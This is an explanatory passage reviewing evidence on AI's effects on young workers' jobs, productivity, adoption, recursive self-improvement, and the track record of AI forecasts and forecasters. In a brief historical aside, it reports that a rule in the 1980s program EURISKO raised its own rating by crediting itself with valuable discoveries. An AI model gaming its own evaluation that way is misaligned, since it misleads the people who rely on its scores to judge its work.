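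The best evidence that AI is responsible for the fall in young workers' employment comes from how people use it. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues used records of what people ask the language model Claude to do. They found that young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks to the model, but did not fall in the same way where people mostly use it to help with their own work. They call their results descriptive, and exposure to AI alone can't establish a cause because exposed occupations differ from others in many ways.

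Other results weaken the case:

- Exposed jobs boomed during the pandemic and had lost that gain by November 2022, so part of the longer decline is a return to normal. The gap has since gone well below its level of 2018 and 2019, which a return to normal cannot explain.
- Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the estimated gap between the most and least exposed groups, from 18 percentage points to 9. This adjustment may remove some of AI's real effect, because language models are good at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach.
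- In a large national survey, the gap between 2022 and 2024 was only about 2 points, against 13 in the payroll data. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services, but not for education, health and public administration.

The payroll sample also includes few small firms. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) argues that job losses show up before job creation, so a sample of established firms could miss some of the new jobs.

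Government records support the general pattern. Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, found that employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12 per cent over ten quarters in the most exposed combinations of industry and state, mainly because employers hired less. But *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) reports that Fairlie and Wu found no significant relative rise in unemployment among recent US graduates. Both findings can be true because a graduate who wanted to program but works in a café counts as employed. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) cites an underemployment rate of 42 per cent for recent graduates, compared with an unemployment rate of 5.6 per cent.

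### The remote-work explanation

In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue that many studies have confused the effects of AI with those of working from home. The same occupations tend to rank high on both, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Remote work gives firms a reason to prefer experienced people, because beginners are harder to supervise at a distance and may learn more slowly.

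Researchers examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. When they analysed exposure to AI and to remote work separately, high exposure to either predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires. When they included both in one equation, the effect of remote work remained, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

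Suppose AI has no effect and remote work lowers the junior share by 5 points. If the two kinds of exposure have a correlation of 0.77, a study that measures only AI exposure will still find a fall of roughly 3.9 points (0.77 × 5). If instead AI causes the 5-point fall and remote work has no effect, a study that measures only remote work will find the same 3.9 points, so neither separate estimate identifies the cause.

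The timing makes remote work a more likely explanation than AI for the early part of the decline in junior hiring. The economist David Deming, quoted in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), says the decline began about six months before ChatGPT appeared, when few firms could have replaced beginners with AI.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that exposed young workers also did worse in jobs that are hard to do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. Adjusting for Lambert and Schindler's own measure of remote work reduced the payroll gap only from 18 points to 15. The reply is fairly strong, although online banking was already reducing the need for tellers.

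Part of the disagreement may come from the data. Lambert and Schindler use online CVs to identify junior jobs, while the payroll study uses workers' ages. The causes may also have changed over time, with remote work and the end of the pandemic boom explaining most of the fall in 2022 and 2023, and AI adding to it later. That would fit the widening of the payroll gap since July 2025, but not Tucker's finding that hiring fell immediately after ChatGPT's release.

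Deming suggests another link in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*. He thinks remote work split junior jobs into separate on-screen tasks, which made them easier to give to a machine. If so, it may not be possible to divide the decline neatly between remote work and AI. A better test would compare firms that adopted AI but kept people in the office with firms that went remote without adopting AI. The researchers cannot currently make that comparison with ADP's records because they do not know the firms' identities.

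Conversable Economist's *The Job Market for Recent College Graduates* (2026) adds that pandemic schooling may have left recent graduates with weaker skills, and that all three explanations may be partly true.

### More code, but not much more software

If AI makes workers more productive, their output should rise. Demirer, Musolff and Yang reported in September 2026 that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and that downloads had not risen to match, according to MIT Sloan.

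Writing code is only part of making software, which could explain much of the first gap. Suppose coding takes up a share s of the work and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast, while everything else takes as long as before. Releases would rise by 30 per cent if

1 / (1 − s + s/2.8) = 1.3

which gives s ≈ 0.36. So the figures are consistent with coding being about a third of the job. The lack of extra downloads is harder to interpret. People may not have wanted the additional software, or they may simply have had no more time to use it.

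Workers' own estimates of their productivity are unreliable. In a randomised trial in early 2025, METR had 16 experienced programmers complete 246 tasks, some with AI tools and some without. They took 19 per cent longer with the tools but believed afterwards that the tools had made them 20 per cent faster. The tools have improved a great deal since, so the measured slowdown is out of date, but the trial is still a good reason to distrust self-reports.

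Economists also disagree about the total effect. Fortune (2026) reports that Daron Acemoglu of MIT gets far lower estimates than Brynjolfsson. In 2024 Acemoglu multiplied three numbers: the share of work exposed to AI (about 20 per cent), the share of that work worth automating within ten years (23 per cent), and the average cost saving (about 14.4 per cent). The result is

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066

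or a productivity gain of less than 1 per cent over a decade. The method is reasonable for small changes, but the answer depends heavily on inputs from early systems. If 60 per cent of the exposed work were worth automating and the saving were 30 per cent, the gain would be 3.6 per cent. The calculation also leaves out new products and any effect of AI on research.

### Adoption, revenue and investment

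The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they use AI. Only 3.7 per cent did in September 2023, according to Employ America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment*. The Bureau changed its question in November 2025, so later figures are not directly comparable with earlier ones. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that the share measured by the new question had risen from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months.

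AI is probably used more widely than expert systems ever were, since those were expensive and mostly belonged to large companies. But a firm counts as a user whether it has automated a department or occasionally drafts an email with a chatbot. Personal computers also spread to most firms without replacing most workers. Adoption can therefore show that AI is more useful than expert systems were, but not that it will automate most work.

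Fast-growing revenue is a weaker test, because the AI industry of the 1980s more than doubled in size every year on average before its market crashed. OpenAI says its annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025. The present sums are far larger than those of the 1980s, so they are harder to dismiss as spending on experiments. Whether customers renew their contracts once they have counted the cost of checking and correcting the output would be more informative. Many buyers of expert systems gave up on them when they discovered what maintenance cost.

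Investment mostly measures what investors expect. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. That is equivalent to over 2 per cent of US output, although some of it is not for AI or will be spent outside the US. British railway investment reached about 7 per cent of national income in 1847, after a mania that ruined many shareholders, but the railways were still useful. Neither a boom nor a crash in AI shares would therefore show whether the technology will succeed.

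### Slow diffusion and faster research

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish between inventing new methods, developing products and adopting them. Invention can be fast while product development and adoption are slow, because organisations have to change how they work and because mistakes can cause serious harm in fields such as medicine.

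Electricity is the main precedent cited for a long delay between a new technology and its productivity gains. Power stations opened in the early 1880s, but electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and about half by 1920. Factory owners gained little from replacing one large steam engine with one large motor. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building.

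This account fits radiology, driverless cars and the small effect on total employment so far. The main objection is that AI might do some of the reorganising itself, which an electric motor could not. AI developers also adopt their own products unusually quickly. If AI speeds up AI research, its capabilities could improve much faster than the history of other technologies suggests.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, model how strong this feedback would have to be. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, so that doubling A halves the computing needed to train an equally capable model. Progress accelerates by itself, with no extra researchers or computers, if

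e₁ + e₂ × e₃ > 1

Here e₁ is the percentage change in the pace of improvement when A rises by 1 per cent and capabilities stay the same. It is usually well below 1, because good ideas get harder to find. The other two terms describe the feedback. A 1 per cent rise in A raises the models' capabilities by e₃ per cent, and a 1 per cent rise in capabilities speeds up the research by e₂ per cent.

For example, if e₁ is 0.4, e₂ is 0.8 and e₃ is 0.5, the total is 0.8 and growth slows unless companies keep adding people and computers. If better agents raise e₂ to 1.4, the total is 1.1 and growth accelerates. Good's argument that an ultraintelligent machine would set off an intelligence explosion therefore also has to assume that new ideas don't become too hard to find, since that could slow even fully automated research.

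Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the feedback from AI to AI research can sustain an acceleration if each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, makes that research at least 15 per cent more productive. Their rough estimate of the actual figure since the launch of coding agents is 9 per cent. Over ten points, research would become about 2.4 times as productive at 9 per cent, compared with about 4 times at 15 per cent. So the feedback seems too weak, but they think it has been getting stronger.

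The 9 per cent is uncertain because it relies on reports of how much AI helps engineers, and METR's trial showed how wrong such reports can be. Bottlenecks could also stop an acceleration soon after it began. Suppose half the computation used in training goes to a process that AI can improve and half to one that it cannot. If AI cut the first process to a hundredth of its original computation, training would still need 50.5 per cent of the original total, so its efficiency would not quite double.

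An acceleration might also be narrow. AI could become very good at improving algorithms, where a program can check the result, without improving as quickly at managing a building project. In that case Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about most of the economy even while AI research sped up.

Earlier waves had some feedback too, since engineers have long used computers to design better computers. Around 1980 Douglas Lenat, who later began Cyc, wrote EURISKO, a program that could revise its own rules of thumb. One of its rules gained a high rating by adding itself to the list of rules responsible for valuable discoveries. Its progress eventually stalled, and Lenat decided that the program needed far more knowledge of the world. The strength of the feedback, rather than its existence, could therefore be a good test of whether the present wave is different.

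The speed of AI progress does not reveal how strongly that progress amplifies itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows that progress can be rapid without such amplification, for instance because companies are buying more computers, and that amplification can begin before any acceleration is visible. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask AI companies to publish how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running their own models, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. They found no public data on how much computing the companies use to run models for research.

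## Whether past failures count against present forecasts

Test scores and economic figures are open to dispute, so many people use a simpler argument, that present forecasts of automation are probably wrong because confident forecasts were wrong before.

### The argument from past failure

In about 1983, the economist Robin Hanson gave up a physics doctorate to work on AI at Lockheed, in the middle of the expert-systems boom. In *This Time Isn't Different*, he argues that similar booms have come every few decades for centuries. Each time, people announce that machines are about to put everyone out of work, but machines go on displacing workers at a slow and fairly steady rate. Hanson was answering a columnist who thought that cheaper hardware, better algorithms and more data had changed things. He replied that most of the earlier booms had all three as well.

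He also explains how machines could improve quickly while jobs change slowly. Suppose a machine can replace a worker once its ability reaches a threshold for that job, and that these thresholds are spread evenly over 20 orders of magnitude. Every tenfold improvement then displaces 5 per cent of jobs. If machines improve tenfold every five years, they will be a million times better after 30 years and will have displaced only 30 per cent of jobs, or 1 per cent a year.

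The assumption that thresholds are evenly spread is the weak point. If 60 per cent of jobs had thresholds within the same three orders of magnitude, the same rate of improvement would displace them all in 15 years, four times as fast. The earlier record would have given no warning, because machines had not yet reached that range. This clustering is plausible if many office jobs depend on the same few abilities, such as understanding written instructions.

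The usual reply to Hanson is that present machines may have an ability that earlier machines lacked. Long runs of failed predictions do sometimes end this way. In 1996 a sceptic could have pointed out that a computer chess champion was almost thirty years overdue, and Deep Blue beat Kasparov the following year.

But this reply is not enough by itself, because every boom had something new. The General Problem Solver had general rules of thumb, and expert systems had specialists' knowledge. A new ability matters most if its absence explains why earlier programs failed. There is a good case that language models have such abilities, since they can use broad knowledge of the world and follow instructions in ordinary language, and the lack of both held back translation programs and expert systems. This undermines the inference that the forecasts must fail again, but it does not show that they will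 succeed, because a machine can gain one missing ability and still lack another, such as the judgement to run an open-ended research project.

### How much a false alarm proves

Suppose that when an ability is far off, people make bold forecasts about it 90 per cent of the time, and that when it is near they always do. Hearing a bold forecast then changes the odds that the ability is near by the factor

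P(forecast | near) / P(forecast | far) = 1 / 0.9 ≈ 1.11

Someone who started with a 10 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 9, should move to about 11 per cent. The forecast provides almost no evidence, but it does not make the ability any less likely. Past false alarms are a reason to ignore such forecasts and examine what the machines can do.

A bold forecast counts against itself only if people make such forecasts more often when the ability is far off than when it is near. This could happen if researchers exaggerate most when progress is poor and money is short, as Patrick Winston remembered them doing. Even then, the effect would be small. If the chance of a bold forecast were 90 per cent when the ability is far off and 80 per cent when it is near, hearing one would multiply the odds that the ability is near by 0.89, lowering a 10 per cent chance to 9 per cent.

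The 90 per cent figure is probably also too high for human-level AI. Muehlhauser found that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, partly because they remembered the earlier mistakes. If bold forecasts appear only half the time when the ability is far off, the factor is 2, and hearing one raises a 10 per cent chance to 18 per cent.

The years of failure are better evidence than the failed forecasts. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of a first success from the number of attempts so far. After n years without success, the chance of success within the next m years is

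m / (n + m + 1)

Laplace's rule of succession, applied to the 70 years since the Dartmouth workshop, gives a 10/81 chance, or about 12 per cent, of human-level AI in the next ten years. The rule counts years rather than forecasts, so doubling the number of failed forecasts would not change this figure. But it treats every year as an equal attempt, although AI research now involves far more people and computers than in 1960. If the next ten years bring as much research as the last 70, and each unit of research counts as an attempt, the same rule gives about 50 per cent. Neither figure is very reliable, because the result depends so heavily on what counts as an attempt.

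### The record of AI predictions

The factor of 1.11 depends on treating all bold forecasts as alike. If some forecasters have done better than others, their forecasts deserve more weight. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI*, looked for better forecasters among 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. They reduced each prediction to a single year and found that experts were often fifty years apart. About a third of the expert predictions put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern.

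They also tested a popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths, in time to save them. The theory fit the data poorly, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that their data had no column for expertise. They had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority or on something else, such as a model, so I. J. Good and Hans Moravec appeared as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction. When Armstrong sorted the forecasters properly, 54 per cent of predictions by people working specifically on human-level AI put it 10 to 25 years away, against 27 per cent for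 other AI researchers. This difference does not show which group was right.

The collection is also narrow. Muehlhauser found that about 70 per cent of the 65 predictions in a cleaned version came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. The people who gathered the predictions worked with an institute that one of those futurists had co-founded, and might have found different ones if they had known other people. Informal memory is an even less reliable guide than the collection, because people have exaggerated famous early forecasts when repeating them, as they did with the *Life* quotation.

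Some patterns remain in the cleaned data. The founders of the field were unusually optimistic. All six predictions from before 1980 were for less than 30 years ahead, and 30 years is the median for the whole collection. According to AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, that would happen by chance only 1.6 per cent of the time (½⁶). AI Impacts also found that people who volunteer a prediction in public tend to give dates about ten years earlier than similar people who answer a survey.

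Armstrong and Sotala explain the poor record without relying on the faulty column. They argue that experts judge well when they quickly find out whether they were right, but someone who predicts human-level AI may wait decades to find out. They also distinguish work that mainly needs time and money, which managers can schedule fairly well, from work that needs a new idea, which nobody can schedule. Anyone who forecasts AI as the first kind of work has to show that no new idea is missing.

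Forecasters were overconfident about other technologies too. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they thought very likely by 2000, from business computers to human hibernation. A panel later judged about 45 per cent of them accurate. Muehlhauser concludes in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (2016) that Kahn and Wiener had probably expected 90 to 95 per cent to be accurate.

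### Panels that were too slow

Since 2020 forecasters have predicted scores on particular benchmarks, often only a year or two ahead, so their predictions can be checked. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a forecasting contest on two benchmarks. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on subjects from school to professional level, and MATH has problems from contests for strong high-school students. The blog Planned Obsolescence reports that the forecasters expected the best model to score 57 per cent on MMLU by June 2022, but it scored 68. They expected about 13 per cent on MATH and thought anything above 20 extremely unlikely, but the best model scored 50. Steinhardt had expected even slower progress.

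A larger tournament in 2022 had a similar result. Its 169 participants were specialists and "superforecasters", people with exceptional forecasting records on other subjects. They estimated the chances of various outcomes on three language and mathematics benchmarks, and of an AI system reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which one did in July 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and specialists 24.6 per cent. For the gold medal, the figures were 2.3 and 8.6 per cent. The same people were too optimistic about cheap green hydrogen and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not simply pessimistic about technology. The four AI errors were not independent, because better language models affected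 all four results.

Surveys of AI researchers show that a good forecasting record can turn out to be luck. In 2016, Katja Grace asked 352 researchers when machines would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a school history essay. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, checked the answers in 2023 and found that six milestones had come early, six were late, and most of the rest were not yet due. Grace repeated the survey in 2022. By 2023, machines had reached nine of the milestones, all sooner than the new median forecasts. They had reached some of these before the 2022 survey. The researchers expected a machine to play poker at championship level in 2027, but one had done so in 2019.

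Alexander suspects that people answer with a length of time that sounds reasonable for a problem of that difficulty, whatever the year. If everyone did this, the predicted dates would have moved by six years between the surveys, whereas they would not have moved if everyone had a fixed date in mind. The median shift was three years. The wording of the question also made a large difference. In 2016 the median date was 2061 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2138 for machines that could do every occupation.

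*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) examined forecasts on 69 Metaculus questions and found no overall bias. Forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. Some of the computing questions were about supercomputers that have little to do with AI.

RAND's 1964 panel made its largest errors by expecting progress too soon, whereas the forecasts of 2021 were too cautious. The comparison is imperfect because the RAND panel forecast products decades ahead, while recent panels mostly forecast test scores. Forecasts in the 2010s about products such as driverless cars were still too early. Assuming that today's forecasts are too cautious because those of 2021 were would repeat the mistake of dismissing them because older forecasts failed.

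### Public claims that ran ahead

The heads of AI companies have mostly predicted progress too early. Each year the writer jessicata collects dated claims about AI and checks those whose dates have passed, most recently in *2025 in AI predictions*. In 2024 Elon Musk said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human the next year, which she marked mostly false. He then said it might happen in 2025, and if not, in 2026 for sure. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expected AI to be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months. She marked this false, though readers disputed what he meant by "the code". Anthropic reported that AI wrote over 80 per cent of the code it merged into its products and systems in May 2026, so his forecast was too early even for his own company.

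Jessicata notes that people who expect little to happen seldom announce it, so her sample leans towards bold claims. It also includes some predictions that underestimated AI, such as her own doubt that models would solve a word puzzle.

The deadline for Anthropic's largest forecast has not yet passed. In March 2025, the company told the US government that it expected AI systems to match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* proposes counting the forecast as wrong if, by the start of July 2027, AI clearly cannot automate AI research, remote scientific work or most remote office jobs. The post gives the forecast about a 6 per cent chance of coming true.

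The post also sketches intermediate milestones. Models would complete most one-day engineering tasks inside an AI company by March 2026, and most two-week tasks by June. As a rough guide, the post assumes that models' time horizon on such tasks is half the horizon METR measures. The March milestone therefore requires a METR horizon of 16 hours, which Claude Mythos Preview roughly reached that spring. The June milestone requires about 160 hours, ten times the longest horizon METR can measure reliably.

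*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, is easier to grade because it includes many numbers. In the story, AI takes over the programming at a leading company early in 2027 and, by speeding up its own development, becomes far more capable than people within the year. Not all of its authors considered 2027 the most likely date. One of them, Eli Lifland, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the timeline was close to the lead author's median forecast when they started writing.

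AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) finds that measured progress ran at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, the software-repair benchmark, was 74.5 per cent in mid-2025, below the forecast of 85. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion. The group was grading its own predictions, and the overall figure depends on how it combined the results. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75 per cent, but nearly half of those concern computing power. The result for METR's time horizons also depends on the baseline, because the group had published a faulty graph. Progress was at 66 per cent of the pace shown on that graph, but 104 per cent of the pace in the group's actual model.

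A pace of 65 per cent would still be very fast. The graders calculate that, at that rate, the events the scenario sets in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, or about a year later if growth in computing and staff slows. One of the graders later wrote in the newsletter Second Thoughts that revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario.

In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, described what he expected up to 2026. Alexander judges in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo got nearly all of it right, but Alexander helped write *AI 2027*, so he is not neutral. Two of the misses Alexander lists were events that came sooner than Kokotajlo expected. For example, a program beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2022 instead of 2025. One success is weak evidence, because many people make forecasts and somebody is likely to do well.

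### The forecasts for 2025

Epoch AI helped review a survey in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most of them worked in AI or had studied it, and half of the group expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. If enthusiasm leads people to exaggerate, this group should have overestimated AI's progress.

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
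|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (1 = human expert) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, ordinary computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's main problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

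The forecasts were too high on only one of the five benchmarks, and flaws in that benchmark may partly explain the error. OpenAI's audit found faulty tests in about 16 per cent of the benchmark's problems, so a model that solved all the others would score about 84 per cent.

The revenue forecast was only about half the actual figure. The survey gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion instead of about $6.4 billion, but that doesn't fully explain the error. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling from the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion, whereas revenue grew almost fivefold. This fits poorly with the common view that enthusiasts are right about test scores but too optimistic about usefulness. Forecasters did overestimate public concern more than threefold, but that measures attention more than use.

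### Trends and demonstrations

The forecasters of the 1960s mostly reasoned from demonstrations, as Léon Dostert had in 1954 when he based his forecast for machine translation on a single program. Unlike a demonstration, a series of measurements at least provides a rate of progress, and anyone can check whether earlier extrapolations from it worked.

Simple extrapolation has a respectable record. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did no better than a formula that continued the existing trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but still did not clearly beat the formula. These results cover all the subjects in the tournament, many of which change slowly, so they are weaker support for extrapolating trends in AI.

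Progress can also outpace a trend. When researchers introduced the MATH benchmark in January 2021, the best model scored about 7 per cent, and larger models did only slightly better than small ones. The researchers concluded that real progress would need better algorithms. Within 18 months a model scored 50 per cent. In late 2025 Redwood Research projected from METR's time-horizon trend that models would reach a horizon of 16 hours by the end of 2026. Claude Mythos Preview reached that horizon more than six months early.

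Which trend a forecaster extrapolates can matter as much as whether to extrapolate at all. Going from a horizon of 16 hours to a working month of 167 hours requires about 3.4 doublings. That would take about two years at METR's long-run rate of one doubling every seven months, but about ten months at the rate since 2024, one every 89 days.

Even an accurate trend can be used to predict only what it measures. Someone who plotted the strength of chess programs in the 1970s and 1980s could have reasonably guessed when one would beat the world champion, but would have been wrong to believe, as Simon and Newell did, that chess would reveal the principles of all intelligence. RE-Bench is closer to real work than chess is, but it has only seven tasks, with clear goals and quick feedback, while research at an AI company involves millions of lines of code and many projects at once. Developers also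 train for well-known benchmarks, so scores can rise faster than the ability to do similar work elsewhere.

This is why people can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about jobs. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland, who expects full automation fairly soon, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that it is several decades away. They differ largely over how much benchmarks reveal about full automation. So far, accuracy on short-term forecasts has not shown which long-term view is right. In the survey for 2025, people who expected machines to outdo workers at everything by 2030 forecast about as accurately as those who expected it later. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-term questions also had almost no relation to beliefs about long-term risks.
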